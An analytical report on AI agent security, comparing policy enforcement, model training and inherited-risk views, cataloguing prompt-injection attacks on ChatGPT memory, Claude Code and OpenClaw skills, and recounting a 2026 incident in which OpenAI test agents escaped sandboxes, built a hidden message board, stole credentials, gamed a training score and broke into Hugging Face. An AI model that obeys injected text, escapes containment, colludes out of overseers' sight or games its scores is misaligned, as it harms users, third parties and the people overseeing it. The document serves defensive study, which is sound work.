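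An agent may also have good reason to follow instructions it finds during a task. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a useful summary might cover both. Christodorescu and colleagues think this differs from prompt injection in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents cannot reliably tell where an instruction came from. A second language model could predict the right policy for each new task, but the owner would again be relying on a model's judgement.

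Another difficulty is that people write policies in ordinary language. A company may tell its agent not to share sensitive data, but "sensitive" has no formal definition, and what it covers depends on the situation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets out an ideal test for translating a natural-language policy N into a formal policy P. The two should agree on every decision:

N allows action a in state s ⇔ P allows action a in state s, for every action a and every state s the system can reach

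Nobody can check directly whether P matches N, because N is ambiguous and any automated judge of its meaning will sometimes be wrong. The paper divides the problem into three research tasks: tying words such as "trusted" to specific things in the system, finding restricted forms of language that make the comparison more reliable, and limiting how far P can still differ from N. Until researchers succeed, a monitor can perfectly enforce a policy that differs from N. For example, if the invoice company's formal policy allows any payment below a limit to a listed vendor, the unwanted subscription renewal passes every check.

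The third difficulty is the semantic gap, the difference between what a policy is about and what the monitor can observe. In an ordinary computer, each layer can interpret the requests it handles. The operating system controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which cookies a website receives. An agent turns an instruction like "tell them we're done" directly into clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't easily distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project.

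Two remedies find or add a layer where the agent's actions are easier to interpret. ceLLMate checks the web messages that the agent's clicks produce, which reveal more about the action than the clicks do, but it needs information from the website's developers. In CaMeL and FIDES, the model writes its plan as a program that other software can analyse. This approach works best when the agent's tools have clear functions, such as "send email", and is harder to apply to an agent with a general command line.

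Labels cause the fourth problem. When a language model combines several inputs, nobody can yet tell reliably which of them shaped its output. The safe assumption is that the output carries every label that any input had:

L(output) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ)

In the GitLab case, once the private key is in the context, everything the agent writes counts as secret. The monitor would block a comment containing the key, but it would also block a comment that only says "we're done". As the agent reads more documents, every output ends up with every label, and the labels stop being useful.

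The owner can allow exceptions, such as letting a person approve the release of a particular sentence, but deciding safely who may approve what is an old, unsolved problem. The paper also suggests measuring each input's influence, perhaps by removing it and seeing how the agent's actions change. This would replace a firm label with an estimate, so the approach would lose some of the certainty that makes it attractive.

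The paper also points to an advantage of explicit rules over retraining. Removing a permission cannot make a previously blocked action possible, as long as the monitor works correctly and the rules keep their meaning. Retraining a model to resist one attack gives no such assurance about other attacks.

### The case for training the model

A monitor can enforce only written rules, and many decisions fall outside them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Software can cap the amount, but someone still has to judge whether a customer deserves a refund, and customers may lie about a missing one or make threats.

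OpenAI finds that the most effective prompt injections increasingly resemble this sort of deception. In a 2025 example, an email about a company restructuring listed ordinary tasks, such as finishing job descriptions. It also claimed that the reader's AI assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for detailed research on the day's emails about new employees.

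According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text as safe or malicious usually miss such emails because they have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. The agent's model is better placed to catch them because it has the user's request and could detect that the user never asked it to submit anything to a compliance system.

Developers have several ways to train models to use that context. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes three methods. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to follow instructions only from the instruction channel. Instruction Hierarchy trains it to prioritise instructions from more privileged sources. SecAlign trains it to prefer responses that carry out the authorised task over those that obey injected text. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection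 Attacks*, OpenAI also uses language models as automated attackers. When these attackers find a new kind of attack that works, OpenAI retrains the agent's model to resist it.

OpenAI reports that most of the attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT leak secrets from a conversation fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse. This directly supports the training position, and it comes from a company that sees many attacks. But OpenAI gives no figures, and it would not know about attacks that succeeded without anyone noticing.

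In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) report that training Gemini on attacks made it harder to manipulate without noticeably damaging its performance elsewhere. They believe that protecting users requires a model that can judge the risk of malicious instructions, but they call this training "clearly not sufficient" by itself.

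Their description of the attacker helps to explain why. The attacker wants a piece of text, x, that will work for many different user requests u and many different pieces of private data d:

x* = argmaxₓ E[A(M(u, d, x), d)]

Here M(u, d, x) is what the model produces when all three are in its context. A is 1 if that output contains a tool call that sends the private data to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over requests and data that the attacker can't see in advance, so x* is the text with the highest average chance of success. Because the developer can train on only a sample of all the possible texts the attacker can search, training can make the search much harder but can't guarantee that it will fail.

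Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so more capable models aren't necessarily more resistant. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human worker, but says this won't always be feasible or cost-effective.

Neither laboratory relies on training alone. OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism detects when an agent would send something it learned in a conversation to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wants users to be able to trust an agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend".

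Such a colleague would also have questioned the subscription renewal, which involved no attack. To judge such cases, an agent needs to know more than the user's latest instruction. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* therefore proposes a lasting profile of the agent's role and what the developer and the organisation want. Shi and colleagues focus on injected instructions, so their results are weak evidence that training will keep an agent within its task when nobody is trying to mislead it.

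### Ambiguity and variable behaviour

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that training can substantially reduce successful attacks and that controls outside the model have drawbacks, but it objects to using the model as the only barrier.

One reason to enforce security outside the model is that instructions are ambiguous. A request to "tidy up the shared folder" could mean sorting the files or deleting some of them, and an agent whose permissions depend on its own interpretation may choose the wrong one. An explicit policy can rule out deletion whatever the model decides. This argument is only partly convincing, because whoever writes the policy has to interpret the same request, but someone can inspect that interpretation before the agent reads any outside content. The case for relying on the model's judgement is strongest when a task takes shape as the agent works, because there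 may be no good time for that inspection.

The other reason is that a model may respond differently to the same request. A developer can remove the randomness from its word choice, but an attacker can still reword an attack until one version works. Adding a second model as a guard can help, although researchers have bypassed such pairs by developing a separate attack on each model and combining the attacks.

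How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reads 10,000 outside documents a month and that one in 1,000 contains an attack. If training stops 95% of these attacks, six a year will succeed on average. If the agent can only issue refunds of up to £50, those six would cost the company at most £300. If it can make payments of up to £20,000, they could cost £120,000. The same model might be secure enough for the first job but not the second, because of a limit set outside the model.

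Products and designs from both sides often combine the two methods. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a model to assess proposed actions but also has permission rules and an optional sandbox. The two sides mainly disagree about which method the owner should be able to depend on when the other fails.

### The case that the risks are inherited

A company might agree that it needs controls outside the model but doubt that it needs new ones. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise organisations to handle agent security within their existing cyber security frameworks. They reason that AI systems are software running on hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other software, so organisations can apply methods they already use, such as managing identities, monitoring systems continuously and preparing for incidents.

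In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an organisation has an agent that sorts customer-support requests and looks up account details. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component and, because the agent still relies on the original permission decision, can use account functions that should require a new check each time. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Each of these mistakes could occur with ordinary software, and security teams know how to correct them.

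*Agentic AI's Next Breach Will Start in the API Path*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, describes how agents end up with excessive permissions. A team gives an agent broad access so that a trial will run smoothly, the trial turns into everyday use, and nobody takes responsibility for reviewing the access. Companies have made the same mistake with service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people. The article argues that agents expose old weaknesses and make them matter sooner, and that better training cannot make up for excessive permissions. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, likewise argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit.

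The British authorities have kept to this approach since the incidents of 2026. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said that following established security fundamentals "remains essential". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency's interim advice of 20 August was to give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials where possible, and to block network connections unless the task needs them. The NCSC also advises against relying solely on the model's built-in safeguards.

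Most of this advice would suit a conventional service account. But the NCSC also warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them, which a program with a fixed routine would not normally do. The systems researchers discuss whether containment can hold against very capable models, using the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident as their main example.

Few supporters of this position say existing practice is complete. ASD's ACSC and its partners acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and that the tools and standards for securing agents are immature. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) recommends a version of "zero trust", an established approach in which systems verify each request, even one from inside the company's network. But it also notes that agents differ from typical software because they mix instructions and data.

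The more fundamental objection is that permissions specify what an agent can reach but not what it should do with that access. TechRadar's *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete*, by a co-founder of the security company Token Security, describes a shop's sales assistant that has no access to personally identifiable information. When someone asks it which customers are likely to cancel, it combines activity logs, support requests and purchase histories into a list of specific people. It has permission to use each source, but the shop never meant it to identify anyone.

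The example shows that access control is incomplete, which is a weaker claim than the title makes, because without access control the assistant could have read the customers' names directly. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, makes much the same point about incompleteness in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*. OpenAI's distinction between access and authorisation also rests on it. Token Security and Sequretek both sell security products, so their founders have a commercial interest in convincing buyers that existing controls fall short.

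### What each position predicts

If the systems researchers are right, replacing an easily manipulated model with a robust one should reduce the number of forbidden actions an agent attempts, but should make little difference to how many succeed where the security boundary is complete. The remaining harm should come from actions the policy allowed. The clearest evidence against this view would be an agent that repeatedly gets past a boundary its designers had good reason to think complete. This is hard to judge afterward because investigators can usually find a missing check, so a fairer test would have the designers state the policy and list the checkpoints in advance.

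If the training position is right, attacks should succeed less often as developers improve their models, even when the tools and permissions stay the same and attackers adapt. Unprompted oversteps should become rarer too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attacks in a public competition succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. This seventeenfold difference suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, though the figures don't isolate the effect of training. No model resisted every attack, which is also consistent with the systems researchers' view. It would count strongly against the training position if new models performed no better against adaptive attackers, or overstepped more often as they became more capable.

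If agents mostly inherit old risks, investigators should keep finding shared credentials, excessive permissions and poorly separated networks. Organisations that correct these faults should suffer few serious losses from agents. An ordinary program with the same access should also be able to cause many of the same losses if it malfunctions or an attacker controls it. Harm in a system with narrow permissions, separate identities and working checks would count against this position. The unwanted renewal is close to such a case, since the agent paid a listed vendor an amount below its limit.

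A single incident can seem to confirm all three positions. If an agent obeys a malicious email, uses an overly broad credential and sends data through an unchecked channel, each group can point to the failure it expected. To compare their explanations, investigators would need to determine whether fixing each fault alone would have prevented the loss. That requires records of what the agent read, what its credential allowed and which checks its requests passed through.

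## Reported attacks on deployed agents

Security researchers often attack commercial agents and publish reports that are some of the most detailed records of how an outsider can turn an agent against its user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven such attacks from 2024 and 2025 and matches each to the security principles it violated. The five principles are least privilege, complete mediation, secure information flow, tamper resistance (an attacker cannot alter the components that enforce the policy) and the "human weak link" (a design must allow for people's mistakes).

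| Product and year of report | Where the outsider's text was | What the agent did | Principles in the paper's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | A message to the user | Hid private data in a link for the user to click | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| ChatGPT's memory, 2024 | A website or document | Saved an instruction that leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance, information flow |
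| DeepSeek, 2024 | An uploaded file | Ran a script in the user's browser that stole a login token | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Command-line tools ("Terminal DiLLMa"), 2024 | A malicious prompt | Printed control codes that the user's terminal obeyed | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Computer-use agents ("AI ClickFix"), 2025 | A web page | Copied a malicious command and ran it | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |
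| ChatGPT Operator, 2025 | An issue on GitHub | Copied personal details from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Information flow, human weak link |
| Devin (exposed files), 2025 | A website | Made its files public on the internet | Least privilege, information flow |
| Devin (leaked secrets), 2025 | A site such as GitHub | Sent stored secrets to the attacker | Least privilege, information flow |
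| Amp, 2025 | Text the agent read | Changed its own settings so that the attacker's code could run | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| Cursor, 2025 | A ticket in Jira, a task tracker | Leaked credentials from the project or the user's computer | Least privilege, information flow |
| Claude Code, 2025 | A code file | Leaked secrets through a network command | Least privilege, information flow |

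In the paper's table, all eleven attacks violate secure information flow, six violate least privilege and three violate complete mediation. Tamper resistance and the human weak link each apply to two. The written descriptions differ from the table in three cases. The description of the ChatGPT memory attack adds least privilege, because the app could contact any server even when the user's request didn't require it. The Cursor description adds complete mediation and tamper resistance, and the ChatGPT Operator description omits the human weak link. Based on the descriptions, the totals are seven attacks for least privilege, four for complete mediation, three for tamper resistance and one for the human weak link.

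Most of these attacks were ways of stealing data, so the information flow principle, which covers where data may go, was likely to fit them. The paper also applies the principle to incoming instructions, such as those that Devin, a coding agent, accepted from an unknown source. Because the principle fits every attack, it can't help a company decide which control to build first.

The attacks also largely reflect what one researcher chose to examine, although the paper calls them representative. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported ten of the eleven, and his blog is among the affiliations on the paper. Some attacks depended on the user's settings. The attack on Cursor, another coding agent, worked only if the developer had turned off approval for the Jira connection or switched on a mode that runs most actions automatically. Rehberger's reports on ChatGPT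 and Claude Code record which flaws the companies fixed, but the paper doesn't.

### Planted memories in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's memory feature saves information about a user and adds it to later conversations. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, an early post on the feature, looked at how an attacker might exploit it through connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing. The main danger at the time was that a false memory would lead ChatGPT to misinform the user or promote a scam.

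Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a more serious 2024 attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac. The user asked ChatGPT to look at a website or document that contained the attacker's instructions. ChatGPT followed them and saved a memory with an instruction to send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker's server. Later conversations included that memory, so the leak continued long after the user had left the website. The app sent the data in the address of an image it loaded from the attacker's server, and the image could be invisible.

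Throughout the attack, the user's task stayed the same and ChatGPT kept answering. The planted memory applied to every new conversation, so it worked as an additional standing instruction, much like one from an operator. The attack got in through the memory tool and used the app's ability to display pictures to send data out.

The infrastructure rule that failed was a check that OpenAI introduced in December 2023 to tell the app whether a web address was safe to display. The check ran in the app itself, and at first only the web version had it, so the Mac and Android apps released in 2024 had the old vulnerability. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* doesn't list complete mediation among the principles violated here, although a check missing from some apps seems a clear violation of it.

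Rehberger had reported the picture leak in April 2023 and the planting of memories in May 2024. OpenAI partly fixed the leak but closed the memory report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June he sent a demonstration that combined the two flaws into what amounted to spyware. This is good evidence for analysing an agent's components together, since a reviewer who saw only the memory flaw could reasonably have thought it minor.

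OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024, about 17 months after the first report and three months after the full demonstration. The fix blocked the route the demonstration had used to send data out. But when Rehberger published his account that month, a website could still plant a memory, and the address check still let some information through. An attacker who found another way to send data out could have reused the same planted instruction.

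### An approved command in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read files in a developer's project without asking. It normally asks before it runs a command, but it had a list of exceptions that its developers considered safe. Rehberger found this list in the program's code and asked Claude which commands on it an attacker could misuse. Claude picked out four that look up the network address of another computer. A lookup can carry a small amount of data to whoever runs the server at the other end.

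Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes an attack in which the attacker's instructions were in a code file. When a developer asked Claude Code to analyse the file, the agent followed the instructions, found an access key in the project's settings and sent it out as part of a lookup. The developer never saw a request for approval.

Claude's training gave some protection. Claude refused Rehberger's first, direct requests for the key, so he disguised the request. It also refused to contact addresses that security testers commonly use, so he used an unfamiliar one. This supports the systems researchers' point that an attacker can keep rewording a request, though one researcher's success against a 2025 model is weak evidence about how well current models resist such attacks.

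In this case, the injected text displaced the user's task for a few steps, the agent used its command tool to steal the key, and the rule that failed was the list of commands exempt from approval. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". The approval system applied that list correctly, so a reference monitor that checked every command perfectly against the same list would also have allowed the theft.

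Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and suggested removing the four commands from the list. Anthropic reported a fix on 6 June, in version 1.0.4. Most users received it automatically, and Anthropic later forced the remaining old versions to update.

Similar problems have appeared in Claude Code since. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* describes a flaw in versions before 2.1.163 that let the agent fetch any page on huggingface.co without asking. Anyone can publish AI models on that site, so an attacker could set up a page there and use it to collect data. As with the network commands, the rule approved a name without accounting for everything someone could do with it.

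Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, report another set of flaws that they had disclosed to Anthropic. Claude Code acted on a project's configuration files, so a developer who opened an untrusted project could have an Anthropic access key stolen or unknowingly run an attacker's commands. The attacks seem to have relied on ordinary software settings rather than on persuading the model, so training the model better would probably not have stopped them.

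### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

Researchers carried out the attacks on ChatGPT and Claude Code as demonstrations. In early 2026, criminals began to target users of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw can run commands, change files and use the network, and users extend it by installing "skills". A skill is a small package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent reads when it needs them. Most users get skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace.

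The security company Koi reports in *ClawHavoc* (2026) that it checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. They posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube video summarisers. Their professional-looking instructions required the user to first install another program, which was malware. On Macs, it was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

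By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, more than double the earlier number. ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to less than 8%.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026) identified 314 malicious skills from one publisher. It describes some of the same malware files as Koi, so the two counts probably overlap. One of these skills contained almost no code, and no antivirus program flagged it. The danger was in its instructions, which told the user to download and run something else.

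In much of this campaign, the skills tricked the person rather than the agent. The same trick would work with an ordinary software download, though people may be less suspicious of a request that comes with a tool for their own assistant. Other skills targeted the agent. Trend Micro, another security company, found 39 that manipulated OpenClaw into installing a fake program. One skill that Koi found posed as a weather tool, read the agent's credentials file and sent its contents to an outside website.

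A user of the weather tool had a harmless goal, but the skill supplied the tool that did the damage. Two infrastructure controls were missing. ClawHub did not catch the malicious skills before publishing them, and OpenClaw could use almost everything on the computer unless its owner had set up a sandbox.

A software patch could not solve this problem, because the malicious skills used features that worked as intended. Koi gave ClawHub a list of skills to remove. OpenClaw also began using VirusTotal to scan every skill published on the marketplace (The Hacker News, *Malicious ClawHub Skills*, 2026). The system compares each skill with VirusTotal's records and uploads it for analysis if there is no match.

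According to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, ClawHub has removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious. But between February and May 2026 the team found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. One had a file padded with 22 megabytes of meaningless text, which made it too large for many scanners to process. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them.

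Another of the five skills attacked the agent's goal without installing any malware. It claimed to compare banks, brokers and other financial services. It required the agent to fetch a list of products from the publisher's website before answering a financial question, and to recommend those products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list after the user installed the skill. The user still received advice, but the agent was now serving the publisher's interests. A scanner that looks for malicious programs would find little wrong with this skill.

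### How typical these attacks are

A single demonstration can prove that a path to harm exists in a particular version of a product. To estimate how many attacks succeed, an analyst needs more information:

Expected successful attacks = n × a × s

Here n is the number of times agents encounter outside content, a is the share of those encounters that contain an attack, and s is the chance that such an attack succeeds.

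Rehberger's demonstrations show that s was above zero for the versions he tested, but they give no figure for a, and he doesn't report any victims. Koi's audit comes closer to measuring a, because it found that about 12% of the available skills were malicious. But it doesn't include installation counts, and a malicious skill does no harm unless someone installs it. Malicious skills could make up much more or much less than 12% of installations.

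Published reports could overstate or understate the threat. Researchers look for flaws worth publishing, and companies often fix them before anyone else uses them. The companies that reported on OpenClaw sell security products, so they benefit when people take the threat seriously. But criminals who find a flaw have good reason to keep quiet, and victims might never notice an invisible picture or a stray network lookup.

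Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, offer a wider view. They reviewed 98 sources available by July 2026 and identified 284 distinct attacks, including attacks in the wild, laboratory demonstrations and theoretical descriptions. They put each attack into one of eight classes according to its main mechanism:

| Class | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and their descriptions | 70 | 25% |
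| Prompt injection | 57 | 20% |
| Skills and supply chains | 51 | 18% |
| Memory and document retrieval | 34 | 12% |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 24 | 8% |
| Hidden backdoors | 19 | 7% |
| Messages between agents | 18 | 6% |
| Goals, tasks and planning | 11 | 4% |

The ChatGPT attack is a memory attack, and the OpenClaw skills are a supply-chain attack. The Claude Code attack could count as prompt injection or as an attack on a coding agent, depending on whether the analyst thinks the injected text or the command mattered more. All three resemble attacks that researchers have described many times.

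The delay in the ChatGPT attack is also common. Of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval, 31 take effect only when the agent later recalls the planted content.

Truong-Le and colleagues count few attacks on goals, partly because they usually classify an attack as prompt injection when injected text makes an agent abandon its task, even though the agent's goal has changed. Like the map by Baek and colleagues, their review leaves out failures that involve no attacker.

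Even the total of 284 depends on judgement. Two researchers first made separate lists of 280 and 251 attacks. Of the 367 distinct entries, only 164 appeared on both lists. The researchers chose the same class for 79% of the 159 shared entries with complete labels. They then settled their differences by going back to the sources. The paper warns that its percentages describe the literature, not how common or serious the attacks are in practice.

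Truong-Le and colleagues also examined 660 cases in which a source linked a particular defence to a particular attack. Researchers had tested the defence against that attack in only 278 of them, and it gave strong protection in 32. Most of the 452 defences aimed to prevent or detect attacks. Fourteen were meant to repair a compromised system, and two dealt with wider recovery, such as keeping audit logs and notifying the people affected. Repair mattered in the ChatGPT case because websites could still plant memories after the fix. Rehberger therefore advised users to check their saved memories and delete any they didn't recognise.

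## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed them to. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives a time for each main step and describes failures in the agents' objective, tools and infrastructure. That makes the case a better test of the combined attack surface than a researcher's demonstration, although much of the evidence is a company's account of its own mistakes.

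### The test and its surroundings

The test was ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must produce a working exploit. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified vulnerability.

The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. To install software, they fetched packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines and that could go online to download packages. The agents used Artifactory as a tool, but it was also shared infrastructure, and many runs logged in to it with the same credential.

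To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. The agents also lacked the products' standing instructions and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky tool calls. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other, an unreleased research model of similar size, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to persist at tasks and to work with other agents.

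### Blocked tasks in May

The incident began in training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way to reach the files and tried to make Artifactory fetch them, which failed but left a file in Artifactory. The infrastructure mostly held, and the fault lay in the objective, because the task required access that the sandbox didn't allow.

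Four days later, another agent couldn't find a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload it. From 13 May, more agents found such notes and added their own, until Artifactory held a working message board. The shared credential let each run write where the others could read, so the agents didn't need to exploit a flaw. Tool access was too broad, since an agent that only installs packages doesn't need write access. The infrastructure also failed to keep runs apart as OpenAI intended, because they shared one store.

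By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time. But the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not know about the board or what it meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers.

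Training was meanwhile rewarding similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a good score. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as training went on. Unauthorised communication stayed roughly level overall, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. The objective that failed in these cases was the training score, which rewarded an improperly obtained result.

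### The June compromise and the restart

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. They created accounts that would outlast their runs, and over the next few days they added software that let them run commands on the service. The agents needed both a failure of tool access (the credential) and a failure of infrastructure (the flaw).

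The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The break-in at Hugging Face came two weeks later. The staff's mistake fits the banks' definition of operational risk, which includes failures of people and processes, but an analyst who looked only at the objective, the tools and the infrastructure would miss it.

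The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found the unauthorised administrator account and the added software. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and deployed a rebuilt version on 6 July. New runs no longer received the shared credential, and the rebuild erased the message board.

OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Its repairs had dealt with the known flaws in one service. The agents still had tasks that no model had solved and still depended on Artifactory to fetch things from outside.

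### The intrusion of 11–13 July

At six minutes past midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents were back on the internet.

| Date | What the agents did | Layer that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Reached the internet through Artifactory and built a new message board there | Infrastructure: the rebuilt service still relayed requests and still let separate runs leave text for one another |
| 9 July | Took control of the machine beneath a sandbox, and of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service | Infrastructure: the sandbox gave way, and the application required no login |
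| 10 July | Found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board | Tool access: the leaked credentials gave the agents permissions that nobody had meant them to have |
| 11 July | Uploaded a malicious dataset that exposed Hugging Face's own credentials, then ran commands on its servers | Infrastructure: servers that processed outsiders' data also held production secrets |
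| 12 July | Gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face servers | Tool access and infrastructure: credentials from one server opened others |
| 13 July | Downloaded private source code and proposed a change to it | Tool access: a stolen key allowed both reading and writing |

Agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after running their first command on a Hugging Face server. In all, they ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The proposed change never reached Hugging Face's products. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

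OpenAI did not control every part of this path. It could not have stopped strangers from publishing their Hugging Face credentials or made Modal's customer add a login page. A threat model that covered only OpenAI's network would have left out most of what the agents used after 9 July.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), has the best figures for the number of agents. Two of them work for METR, which measures what AI models can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model powered about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for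 at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

### Detection on 19–20 July

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, more than eight days after agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. The alert concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. The company therefore discovered its part in the break-in because agents had also attacked its own systems, and it might otherwise have taken longer to find out.

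Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine that ran Artifactory. They got onto that machine through a publicly known flaw in its operating system. Monitoring worked this time, but responders acted more slowly than the agents.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public the next day.

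### Unsolved tasks and the message board

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Suppose agents discussed D tasks in total. The share of unsolved tasks that came up is then 0.93D ÷ 198, and the share of the other 700 is 0.07D ÷ 700. D cancels when one is divided by the other:

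(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a task that some model had solved. Because 93% is rounded, the true ratio could be from about 44 to 51. If the 93% counts each task once, the agents discussed at most 213 tasks, and at most about 15 of them came from the 700.

This is a correlation. The board cannot have caused the tasks to go unsolved, since models had failed at them before July. But OpenAI did not make some of a set of similar tasks impossible and compare the results. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, so agents with unsolved tasks had longer to come across the board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part. The unsolved tasks may also have involved different software, giving agents more reason to search for packages. An impossible task could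 have led agents to look for a way around it, or it could have only kept them running until they found one.

Tasks that no model has solved are also not necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators estimate 30–40% of its tasks are impossible with the permitted vulnerability. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. One possible reason is that OpenAI's version of the test accepted a correct flag however the agent obtained it, so a few impossible tasks may have counted as solved.

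Having an unsolved task was also not enough to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents in total used the board.

The May episodes make a causal link more believable because they involved office work and biology, yet also began when an agent couldn't get something its task required. But OpenAI found them by searching its records for this sort of behaviour, and it doesn't say how many agents found a file missing and stopped.

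### How the parts worked on one another

OpenAI's repairs in early July accidentally tested one part of the combination by removing the shared credential while leaving the tasks and the go-between service in place. The credential helps explain what happened in June, but the board returned without it within about two days of the rebuild, because agents found that they could write messages as folder names.

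Artifactory seems to have mattered more. It was the agents' main route to the internet and their main meeting place, so removing it from the sandbox would have blocked this particular path. The objective gave the agents a reason to look for the path, since an agent that can solve its task properly has little use for internet access or a meeting place. The missing safeguards probably made a difference too, because OpenAI later saw far fewer such attempts when it ran the test with production safeguards.

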